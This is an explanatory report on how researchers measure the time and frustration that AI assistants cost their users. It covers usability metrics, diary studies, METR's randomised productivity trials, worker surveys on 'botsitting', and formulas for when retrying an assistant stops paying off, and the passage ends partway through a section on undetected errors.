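# Measuring the time and frustration that AI assistants cost their users

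## What wasted time and frustration mean when people use an AI assistant

AI assistants are programs that respond to requests in ordinary language, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the voice assistants in phones and speakers, and coding tools that write and edit software. Many of their failures injure nobody but waste a few minutes of the user's time. The user asks again, and may get annoyed or give up. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied this kind of loss for about forty years, first with ordinary software and more recently with assistants. "Wasted time" and "frustration" cover several different things, which a small example helps to separate.

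### A spreadsheet formula

A person with a spreadsheet of orders asks an assistant for a formula to total one region's orders for March. The formula runs but adds up every region. They reword the request, and the new formula returns an error. They reword it again and get an apology and the same error. They close the chat, filter the rows by hand and add up what remains. Suppose the original request took three minutes, each rewording took two, and the work by hand took ten.

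An *attempt* is one request to an assistant, together with the waiting and checking that follow it. A *failed attempt* is one whose answer does not serve the user's goal. The person made three attempts, and all of them failed. A *reformulation* is a request for the same thing in different words after a failed attempt, and the person made two. *Abandonment* means ending work on a task with the assistant before reaching the goal. The person did this after seven minutes, but still got the total without the assistant.

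The definition should include typing, waiting and checking, because all three take up the user's time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, timed American adults on 24 short tasks and broke down the time participants spent with a chatbot. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and dealing with the response took 37.6 seconds. A log of how long the model took to reply would leave out more than half of this combined time.

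*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people about conversations with assistants that had gone wrong. Half of them described rewording or repeating the request, often as the first thing they tried. Others restarted the chat, switched to a different assistant or finished the job themselves. "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting," one said, and another stopped giving corrections once the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common these responses are, but they do show that some users respond in these ways.

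*Friction* is a broader term for any event in an interaction that slows or blocks the user's progress, whether or not it proves useful. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this definition and reports friction in 49.7% of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations. Some of this friction was useful. When users directly corrected a misunderstanding, 61.8% of the outcomes were productive, meaning the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. *Unproductive friction*, such as the three wrong formulas, leads to confusion, delay or failure without any of those benefits. If the assistant had first asked whether the date column held real dates or text, the question would also have been friction, but it might have prevented two of the failures.

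Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, have some evidence for that guess. They compared the quarter of sessions (continuous stretches of work between a user and an assistant) that had the best results for the effort with the quarter that had the worst. Friction per turn was almost the same in both (0.77 and 0.79), but the assistant asked probing questions in 44% of its turns in the better sessions and 27% in the worse ones, where users did more of the correcting. The comparison is observational, so the questions may not have caused the better results. Timing and purpose matter as well. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of short writing tasks, raises the possibility that a slowdown that helps someone generate ideas will get in the way of someone looking up a fact.

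A failed attempt wastes the user's time no matter who was at fault, and the failure alone doesn't show who that was. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, Shao and colleagues traced the trouble to both the user, who left something out, and the model, which then misread the request.

There are two ways to count those minutes. *Gross wasted time* is the time the user spent on attempts that contributed nothing to the result. *Net time loss* is how much longer the task took with the assistant than it would have taken without it. The two are equal in the spreadsheet case, but small changes to the case would make them differ.

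| Version of the case (all figures in minutes) | Gross wasted time | Total time with the assistant | Time without it | Net time loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three attempts fail and the person finishes by hand | 7 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| The last attempt works | 5 | 7 | 10 | none (3 saved) |
| The original request works, but the sum takes one minute by hand | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A user can waste five minutes with an assistant and still finish sooner than they would have without it, or finish later even though no attempt was wasted. Measuring gross wasted time also requires deciding what "contributed nothing" means. If one of the wrong formulas had shown the person a function that they then used when doing the work by hand, the minutes spent on that formula would not count as wasted.

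Net time loss is harder to measure because it depends on how long the task would have taken without the assistant. Experimenters can estimate this by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in early 2025 and found that experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a later experiment, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). METR thinks a real speed-up is likely but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. As people rely more on assistants, it becomes harder to observe how long tasks take without them.

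### Time lost, frustration felt and tasks failed

In the spreadsheet case, losing seven minutes is separate from being annoyed and from ending up with the wrong total. This distinction comes from usability engineering, particularly standard 9241-11 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It first appeared as ISO's *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (1998), and the current edition is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018). Both define usability as the extent to which particular users, in a particular setting, can reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction.

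Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals", so a failed task is a failure of effectiveness. Efficiency relates the resources people use to the results they get, and ISO lists time and human effort among those resources. Satisfaction is how well the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. Frustration falls under satisfaction but is narrower. It is the feeling people have when something unexpectedly delays or blocks their progress towards a goal. A user who only finds an assistant's tone too flattering is therefore dissatisfied but not frustrated in this sense.

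In the 1998 edition, ISO suggested calculating time efficiency as effectiveness divided by time. This ratio is useful for comparing successes, but it can't distinguish short failures from long ones. Three useless formulas have an effectiveness of zero, so their efficiency is zero whether the user spent seven minutes on them or seventy. Anyone who wants to know how much time a failure wasted has to record the minutes separately.

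People can lose time using an assistant even when the task succeeds and they feel fine. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,001 people to do short tasks alone or with a chatbot, and excluded wrong and low-quality answers before comparing times. The easy versions of the tasks took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 seconds with the chatbot. Naming the colour made by mixing white and black took about 35 seconds longer with the chatbot. Yet across all the tasks, easy and difficult, people with the chatbot reported less effort and gave lower scores on a question about feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed. In two companion experiments, where participants chose whether to use the chatbot, those who used it reported slightly more effort. The first experiment is better evidence of the chatbot's own effect because it assigned people at random. It used GPT-4o,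 which is now old. A newer model might reply faster, but the user would still have to type or paste the question.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests that people don't notice when a task is slow if it takes little effort, because they confuse saving effort with saving time. This is a conjecture based on earlier research on how people perceive time, and it fits the numbers reasonably well.

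People can get frustrated even when they lose little time and can still reach their goal. In *Frustration*, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023) had 234 people log every frustrating episode during an hour of ordinary computer use. The time lost per episode ranged from one second to an hour. Pop-up windows, which users can usually close in a moment, had a median frustration rating of 6 on a nine-point scale. Frustration had a correlation of only about .25 with time lost, compared with .59 with the importance of the task. These data come from 2021 and concern computers in general. A similar case with an assistant would be the middle row of the table with a deadline added. The person gets the right total three minutes sooner than by hand, but is furious because it took three requests.

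A task can also fail without wasting the user's time or frustrating them. One of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed admitted that, when short of time, "I just copy and paste it without thinking about the feedback." The person with the spreadsheet could have done the same with the formula that added up every region. They would have had a total after three minutes, seven minutes sooner than by hand, and moved on without frustration, but the number in their report would have been wrong. A colleague might lose an hour to the error the following week, or nobody might ever notice it. ISO similarly notes that a user may be unaware that a use error has occurred, meaning an action or omission by the user that leads to an unexpected result.

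Older evidence suggests that time, frustration and success are only loosely related in general, not just in these cases. A meta-analysis of usability studies found that measures of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction correlate at only about .2 on average, so one accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in another. However, *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) reported a factor analysis that pointed to a single underlying quality of general usability, with an objective and a subjective side. The two findings are compatible, since measures with a shared cause can still be weakly correlated. But a shared cause that weak would not let anyone estimate lost minutes from a satisfaction score.

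Imai and colleagues estimated the effort in a session with an AI assistant by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and gave the assistant's tokens half the weight of the user's. Among travel-planning sessions with the same top quality rating, the lowest count was 854 and the highest was 60,324, about 70 times as many. Token counts don't measure time or mood, and a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a worse session. When the task was to summarize related research, sessions with higher counts tended to produce better work. Of the six user ratings the researchers examined, only satisfaction reliably fell as the count rose, while users' confidence in the result increased.

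An evaluation normally needs at least one measure each of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, as ISO concluded in 1998. How these measures are collected also matters. Hertzum and Hornbæk estimated that their participants lost between 11% and 20% of the hour to solving problems and recovering lost work. But they asked only about episodes that participants found frustrating, so they would have missed delays that nobody noticed, such as the ten seconds a chatbot adds to an easy question.

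### From one user to millions

The person with the spreadsheet could say how long the episode took and how it felt. A company with millions of users has to work from records instead. Most of these come from *telemetry*, the data that a product collects automatically about how people use it, such as the time of each request. To analyze the conversations themselves, companies and researchers increasingly use a *model-based classifier*, a language model instructed to read a conversation and label it. Shao and colleagues obtained their friction figures this way.

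Some assistants are also *agents*, which means they can take actions towards a goal, such as searching a database, editing a document or running code. An agent's work takes up the user's time only if the user waits for it, which makes that time harder to measure. Some of the developers who worked with METR found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they often did something unrelated while an agent ran.

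A company that could measure how much time its assistant wastes and how much frustration it causes might try to reduce both through the *training reward*, a score for the model's behaviour that is used in training to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It might also publish the figures with the rest of the product's safety record, though it is not obvious that they belong there. ISO defines "harm from use" as negative consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment, and treats time as a resource under efficiency. Whether lost time should count as a harm anyway is disputed, and depends partly on how good the numbers are. Can anyone measure users' lost time and frustration well enough to treat them as a harm, train against them, or report them?

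## Timing tasks and asking users: what usability research measures

Usability researchers were timing people and asking about their frustration long before chatbots existed. Their two basic methods are to give people a task and watch, and to ask people how things went. Both methods also work for AI assistants, but either can give badly wrong results when the aim is to count wasted minutes.

### Inside a usability test

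In a usability test, each participant tries the same task while a researcher watches or software records the screen. The *completion rate* is the share of participants who succeed, and *time on task* is how long each participant spends on it. The *error count* is the number of wrong steps, such as opening the wrong menu or leaving a necessary detail out of a request to an assistant.

The researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as success and when to stop timing. The person with the spreadsheet in the previous section failed after seven minutes if the task was to get the total from the assistant, but succeeded after 17 if the task was to get it by any means. Tests are also often small, and when eight people out of ten succeed, the rate among all users could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

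Task times are nearly always skewed, because they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. Suppose five people take 2, 2, 3, 4 and 19 minutes. The ordinary average is 6 minutes, which is longer than four of the five needed. Usability researchers therefore often report the *geometric mean*, which they calculate by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to minutes. In this example it is 3.9 minutes, much closer to the median of 3.

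The geometric mean is useful for estimating how long a task usually takes, but it understates how much time people lost in total. If 1,000 users had the same spread of times, they would spend 6,000 minutes altogether, but multiplying the geometric mean by 1,000 gives only about 3,900. Most of the difference comes from the people who got stuck, who matter most when measuring wasted time. The ordinary average gives the right total, but it needs a larger sample because one very slow person can change it a lot.

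A worse problem is that many tests leave people who give up out of the average time, which can make a bad product look fast. In this invented example, ten people try each of two assistants.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Six people who have no trouble | finish in 4 minutes each | finish in 5 minutes each |
| Four people who run into trouble | finish in 14 minutes each | give up after 10 minutes each |
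| Average time of those who finished | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total time divided by tasks completed | 8 minutes | 11.7 minutes |

Assistant B is slower for the first six people, and the other four don't complete the task with it, yet its average time is lower. Reporting the completion rate next to the time would reveal the problem, as would dividing everyone's total time by the number of completed tasks. A more careful method treats the four times as *censored*, meaning that those people would have needed at least ten minutes and perhaps far more. Medical researchers do much the same with patients who leave a trial early.

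To find out how a task felt, researchers have to ask. The quickest way is a single ease question straight after the task, usually on a seven-point scale from very difficult to very easy. A longer questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), dates from the 1980s and came out of the American space agency's research on workload. It has six scales:

- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or how hurried the pace was
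- performance, or how well people think they did
- effort
- frustration

People mark each scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five. In the full version, they also pick the scale in each of the 15 pairs that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six scores.

That average isn't much use for studying frustration, because a hard but satisfying hour can score as high as an easy but infuriating one. The frustration scale alone is more useful, though it covers several feelings at once. Yu and colleagues used it to ask chatbot users how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed they felt. Someone who feels insecure about a difficult subject could score high even if nothing had delayed them.

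None of the six NASA-TLX scales measures lost time. The closest, temporal demand, records how rushed people feel, and someone with a deadline can feel rushed even while working quickly. The performance scale records people's opinion of how well they did, so someone who gets a wrong total without realizing it will probably rate themselves well.

### Combining success and effort in one score

Measures of success and effort can rank systems differently. In the 1990s, two researchers compared two spoken-dialogue systems that gave train times. The one that asked people to confirm each detail succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell whether the extra success was worth the extra time. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed using people's satisfaction ratings to settle such questions.

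In their method, people work through set scenarios, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and then rate how satisfied they are. For each conversation, researchers also measure how much of the right information got across and what the conversation cost the user. A linear regression then finds the weighted mix of success and costs that best predicts the ratings:

Performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …]

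Here κ (kappa) is task success and each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the seconds of delay. The regression estimates the weights, α for success and a separate w for each cost. N puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so seconds and utterances can be combined.

Kappa is the share of details that came out right, corrected for luck:

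κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details the system gets right, and P(E) is the share it would get right by chance. If P(A) is 79.5% and P(E) is 7.9%, κ is about 0.78.

One cost in the formula, the number of repairs, comes close to unproductive friction. A *repair* is an utterance used to fix a misunderstanding, and Walker and colleagues count repairs in fractions. When the system gets the departure city wrong, one caller replies, "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening." This counts as half a repair because it corrects the city but also supplies the time of day, which the system needed anyway. The same approach could work for a failed attempt from which the user learned something.

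Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up data for 16 users. Task success (κ) gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs get 0.78. The system with the lower average κ (0.66 against 0.83) scores higher overall because its users had about 10 repair utterances per conversation, compared with 27 for the other system. Real travellers might care more about catching the right train than about avoiding repairs.

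The regression in this example also included the total number of utterances, but this was so closely correlated with the number of repairs (0.91) that it added little to the prediction, and Walker and colleagues dropped it. This is reasonable for predicting satisfaction, but it means a longer conversation no longer lowers the score unless it contains more repairs. The weights therefore can't be used to value each minute of a user's time. They also reflect only what users notice. If users don't mind a slow chatbot because it saves them effort, a formula fitted to their satisfaction will give the lost time little weight.

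*PARADISE* is still widely used as a baseline, according to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of the field. It is hard to apply to today's assistants mainly because κ requires a key of right answers, which exists for train times but not for a delicate email to a landlord. Even with a key, κ gives a slow train the same credit as an express, as Walker and colleagues point out. They also warn against applying weights from one system or task to another without retesting them.

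### Keeping a diary of frustration

Set tasks can't show how often things go wrong on an ordinary day. In the 2000s, Ceaparu, Lazar and colleagues asked people to use a computer as they normally would for at least an hour and fill in a form each time something frustrated them. On the form, participants reported how long they had spent solving the problem and recovering any lost work. The 111 participants, who were students and people the students observed, lost half of their computer time on average, according to Hertzum and Hornbæk, who reviewed these studies before running their own. Lazar and colleagues repeated the study with 50 professionals and found that they lost 44%.

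These numbers are suspiciously large. The first study told people to report at least three frustrating experiences, which may have encouraged them to find some. That can't fully explain the numbers, since the professionals apparently had no such minimum. A later replication with 21 students found 27%.

Hertzum and Hornbæk dropped the minimum when they ran their own study in 2021. If participants logged nothing for ten minutes, a pop-up reminded them to report a frustration or say there had been none. Of the 234 people in the analysis, 86 reported no frustrating episodes during the hour and 131 reported exactly one. The average loss was between 6.6 and 12.2 minutes of the hour, which is the 11% to 20% given in the previous section.

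The range is that wide because in 33 form entries, fewer than a fifth of the reported episodes, participants recorded losing more than an hour. That was impossible in a one-hour study, and some participants said they had had trouble setting the hours field to zero. Hertzum and Hornbæk got the low figure by changing the hours to zero in those entries, and the high figure, nearly twice as large, by counting each entry as a full hour.

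The diaries also showed that participants never resolved 26% of the episodes, which timing alone would miss. Participants answered follow-up questions about 107 episodes, and in 84% of these the same thing had happened to them before. Hertzum and Hornbæk think this repetition probably made people more frustrated. About a third of the episodes involved a system that was slow, froze or crashed. A confident wrong answer from an assistant is a different kind of problem, so the 11% to 20% range may not apply to assistants.

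The diaries estimate something closer to gross wasted time than to net time loss. They also depend on people's guesses about how much time they lost, which can be quite wrong.

### Timing work with and without AI

METR's trial from early 2025 shows how wrong users' estimates of their own time can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for nearly all of the 246 tasks, whether the developers could use AI.

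Listing the tasks first was important because AI can lead developers to write longer code or split one job into several. The number of lines or finished tasks can then rise without anyone getting more done.

The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On average, economics experts had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

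The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down. The trial relied on the developers' own reports of how long each task took. People may be able to say roughly how long a task took and still have little idea how long it would have taken another way.

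The estimated slowdown depends partly on the statistical method. Comparing the raw average times gives 34%. Becker and colleagues got 19% from a regression on the logarithms of the times. Their regression also adjusted for the developers' forecasts of difficulty, because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some of that reviewing was necessary, so not all of the 13% was wasted. The likely reasons for the slowdown include the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. Someone starting a small project in unfamiliar code might have saved a lot of time with the same tools.

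Those tools were mainly the code editor Cursor and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the result doesn't describe current AI. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimated time saving was 18% for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, as given in the previous section, and 4% for the 47 new developers, with a range from 15% less time to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, though METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates.

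The reason is that many of the most useful comparisons were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation. Others held back tasks, including some that one developer said would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. Some submitted tasks but didn't do them when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. This is the two-assistants problem again. If the undone tasks were the slow ones, working without AI looks faster than it was.

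People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

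Exaggeration may explain part of the gap between 3 and 1.4, but the two questions also measure different things. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may have been barely worth building. Researchers who estimate time saved or lost need to state whether they are counting tasks people would have done anyway or tasks they took on because AI was available.

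### Asking workers about "botsitting"

The largest recent survey in this area, *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), covered time spent rather than time saved. It uses the word "botsitting" for the work of making AI usable, such as giving it background information, checking its answers and fixing its mistakes, and puts the average at 6.4 hours a week. The Work AI Institute, which belongs to the software company Glean, produced the report with academics from several universities. Glean sells a workplace AI platform, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that many AI tools lack the context they need.

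The survey covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on computers. It ran from December 2025 to January 2026. The workers' answers break down as follows:

| Kind of work | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Debugging | 1.7 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

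Respondents also reported that 36% of their AI sessions failed outright, needing a restart or substantial rework. That is a better sign of trouble than the 6.4 hours of botsitting, which include plenty of useful work. Hinds and colleagues count checking an important result and adding facts the AI couldn't have known as productive botsitting. They consider this a small share of the total but don't report its hours separately. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* describes verification and refinement more favorably, as part of responsible AI use.

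The people who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent more of their AI time on botsitting than the people who gained least (40% against 33%). The time is probably not mostly wasted, though this comparison doesn't prove that botsitting helps. A company that tried to reduce the 6.4 hours could discourage people from checking answers, which would lower the hours reported in the survey but lead to more lost time later.

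According to the workers' answers, giving context took the most hours, but debugging was the most tiring. For every additional 10% of AI time that workers spent debugging, they were 40% more likely to say AI wore them out. Being worn out isn't quite the same as being frustrated, and tired workers might also remember the debugging better.

The same workers said that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. Subtracting 6.4 from 11 to get a net saving of 4.6 hours could count the time spent on checking and corrections twice, because some respondents may already have allowed for it when they estimated their savings. The 11 hours is also the kind of estimate that METR's developers got wrong. The 6.4 hours should be somewhat more reliable because it concerns things people did, but few people keep track of the minutes they spend explaining a project to a chatbot. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge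 that faulty memory and the wish to give acceptable answers may both affect their results.

### What controlled studies can and cannot do

Net time loss is how much longer a task takes with an assistant than without one, and only a controlled study can measure both times. Logs of chatbot conversations don't show how long the task would have taken without the assistant, so they could not reveal the ten-second difference that Yu and colleagues found on easy tasks.

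Timed studies are hard to run at scale. METR's first trial took months and 16 skilled people paid $150 an hour, and its estimate still ranged from 2% to 39%. By the time such a study is finished, the models it tested are often out of date.

Natural tasks are also hard to study under controlled conditions. Researchers can compare times easily if they give everyone the same task, but that task may suit the AI unusually well. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment that found a 56% speed-up when programmers built a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data. Letting people bring their own work is more realistic, but they can then hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI.

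METR has since tried a design in which everyone works with AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used one of two Anthropic models to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight. This design can include developers who refuse to work without AI, and it counts only the person's working time, so the time an agent runs unattended is left out. However, it can show only that one model saves time compared with another, and people using either model could still be slower on some tasks than people without AI.

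Records of ordinary use can cover millions of conversations about whatever people wanted to do, but they don't include anyone doing the same task without AI. When the research group Epoch AI studied software engineers' output, it therefore had to rely on language models' noisy estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. METR has also looked for an alternative to trials, using 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code.

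## How to calculate the time an assistant wastes

Someone who can't run a controlled trial can still estimate how much time an assistant wastes from four quantities: how long an attempt takes, how often attempts succeed, how many failed attempts people make before giving up, and how long the task takes by hand.

### From one attempt to an average

Suppose each attempt takes the user *a* minutes, not counting waiting time spent on something else, and succeeds with probability *p*. After *k* failures the user gives up and does the task by hand, which takes *h* minutes. Assume for now that earlier failures don't change the chance of success, and that the user always recognises a wrong answer.

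Everyone makes a first attempt. A share 1 − p of users need a second, (1 − p)² need a third, and so on up to k. Adding up these shares gives the average number of attempts, which is (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / p. The users who fail every time, a share of (1 − p)ᵏ, then spend another h minutes. Altogether:

Expected time = a × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / p + (1 − p)ᵏ × h

Take a 20-minute task, attempts of four minutes each, a 50% chance of success and users who stop after three failures.

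| What happens | Share of users | Minutes on failed attempts | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first attempt works | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| The second attempt works | 25% | 4 | 8 |
| The third attempt works | 12.5% | 8 | 12 |
| All three fail and the user works by hand | 12.5% | 12 | 32 |
| Average | | 3.5 | 9.5 |

The average user finishes in 9.5 minutes instead of 20, although 3.5 of those 9.5 minutes are gross wasted time. But one user in eight takes 32 minutes. Among 1,000 users, these 125 lose a total of 1,500 minutes, and the other 875 save 12,000. A company would leave out the users who lost time if it published only the average saving, and would make a useful product look harmful if it published only the wasted minutes.

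If the chance of success falls to 10%, the expected time rises to about 25.4 minutes, a net loss of 5.4 minutes. About 73% of users now give up. The other 27% still finish in 12 minutes or less and may sincerely recommend the assistant to others.

Subtracting the expected time from h shows where the assistant breaks even:

Time saved = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × (h − a / p)

The first part is the share of users who eventually succeed, which is always positive. The assistant therefore saves time on average when p is greater than a/h and loses time when p is smaller. In the example, it breaks even at a success rate of one in five. Allowing more tries increases the saving or the loss but doesn't change one into the other. Going from one try to three raises the saving from 6 minutes to 10.5 at a 50% success rate, and raises the loss from 2 minutes to 5.4 at a 10% success rate.

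The threshold is much higher for short tasks. If the task takes five minutes by hand, a four-minute attempt has to succeed 80% of the time to break even. If it takes three minutes by hand, even an assistant that always succeeds wastes a minute. This is how a chatbot could slow people down on the easy questions in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, even when its answers were right.

### The futzing fraction

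*The Futzing Fraction* (Glyph, 2025), a blog post by the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, contains a simpler formula with the same break-even point. "Futzing" is American slang for fiddling with something to little effect.

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

W is the time to write a prompt, I is the time the model takes to answer, and C is the time to check the answer. E is the price of the request, converted into minutes of a worker's pay. P is the chance that the answer is good enough for the person to stop prompting, and H is the time the task takes by hand. Without E, the numerator equals *a*, so the fraction equals 1 when p = a/h. When the fraction is above 1, the assistant takes more time than it saves, counting the price as time.

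Glyph gives the example of a task that takes 45 minutes without an assistant. Each attempt with the assistant takes five minutes to write the prompt, one to wait for the output and five to check it. The expected time with the assistant, divided by the 45 minutes, is 0.49 if half the attempts succeed, 0.98 if a quarter do and 1.22 if a fifth do.

The futzing fraction leaves out giving up. It describes someone who keeps trying until the assistant succeeds, however long that takes. In the earlier example with a 10% success rate, the fraction is 2, which means 40 minutes for a 20-minute task. Users who stop after three failures average 25.4. The two formulas fit together as follows:

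Net time loss = share of users who succeed × h × (FF − 1)

A terrible fraction may therefore waste little time if people give up quickly.

Glyph argues that people would get the inputs to this calculation wrong because prompting is like playing a slot machine. Losing ten minutes to a useless answer is forgettable, but a ten-minute prompt that does four hours of work is thrilling, and the user may not notice that six hours of failed prompts came before it. People will then remember too many successes and too little checking, so Glyph advises them to decide in advance how they will record both. This explanation is plausible, and it fits METR's randomised trial, in which developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But the trial didn't test whether memorable successes caused that mistake.

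A team that wants to use the fraction has to measure its own success rate, because rates vary too much between tasks and models for a general rule. The post is weaker on this point, where Glyph argues that the rate realistically starts at 50% and goes down from there because people almost always have to prompt more than once.

### When retries are worse than first attempts

In both formulas, the third attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The real chance is often lower, if only because some tasks are harder for an assistant than others. An assistant that always handles half of its users' tasks and never handles the rest has a 50% success rate, as in the table, but retrying never helps. Half the users finish in four minutes and the other half take 32, so the average is 18 minutes instead of 9.5.

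*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares the assumption that attempts are independent with results from coding agents. One agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems at the first attempt. Under that assumption, it would have solved 98.6% within three attempts, but it solved only 81.2%. After a failure, each further attempt had about an 11% chance of working.

Yang attributes this shortfall to the failed attempts, which stay in the model's *context* (the text it processes before producing its next reply) and lead it to repeat its mistakes. Yang's formula uses one success probability for the first attempt and a lower one for all attempts after a failure. The formula matches the agent's results almost perfectly, but this is weak support for the explanation because Yang chose the second probability to fit those results. Two other agents also fell far short of the independence prediction,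 even though they started afresh each time. One solved 33.2% of its problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five attempts, while independence predicts 86.7%. Yang attributes this to hard tasks remaining hard on every attempt. The same explanation could account for much of the first agent's shortfall.

If later attempts are less likely to succeed, whatever the cause, users should stop sooner. Suppose the first attempt in the running example works 50% of the time and later ones work 10% of the time. Users who try up to three times now average 15.9 minutes, and 40.5% of them give up. If everyone switched to working by hand after the first failure, the average would be 14 minutes. The assistant still saves time overall, but the retries waste an average of 1.9 minutes. A second attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above a/h, and users can't easily tell what that chance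 is.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models do worse as a conversation goes on. The study split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one maths problem, the user asks how long it will be before someone is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

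Models kept 95.1% of their performance when they received all the pieces in a single message, so the splitting itself did little damage. Over several messages, they tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and build on their own wrong answers. A model's best runs were only about 16% worse than before, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. A bad answer late in a conversation may therefore just be the result of a bad run.

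Each message added new information, so these conversations weren't quite retries, and real users behave less neatly than simulated ones. Still, the models did worse with several chances to answer correctly than with one, even though a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

The 2025 experiment used models that are now old. Laban's team later found that newer models lost 33% on average, and some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested assistants that look up documents before answering and found an average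 loss of 11.7% over ten models. These figures aren't directly comparable, but the problem seems to be getting smaller, though it hasn't gone away. Training can probably reduce it further. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) brought several small models back to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies contributed to its failures. They replaced all of them with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clearly right or wrong result, 50.9% of the failures turned into successes, and 14.7% of the successes turned into failures. Some of these outcomes would have changed on any second run. Results on coding tasks got worse on average, perhaps because the model needed its earlier draft.

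This supports Laban and colleagues' advice to start a new conversation after things go wrong and put all the requirements into the first message. Restating everything in the old conversation raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1 to 76.6, while the model scored 93.0 when it had the full instruction from the start. Restarting takes extra writing, and it won't help with a task the assistant can't do.

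### Errors that users miss

So far the user has spotted every wrong answer. If some slip through, the time to put them right comes later. Let *f* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong and *r* the average number of minutes each one eventually costs. The expected time then grows by

(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × f × r

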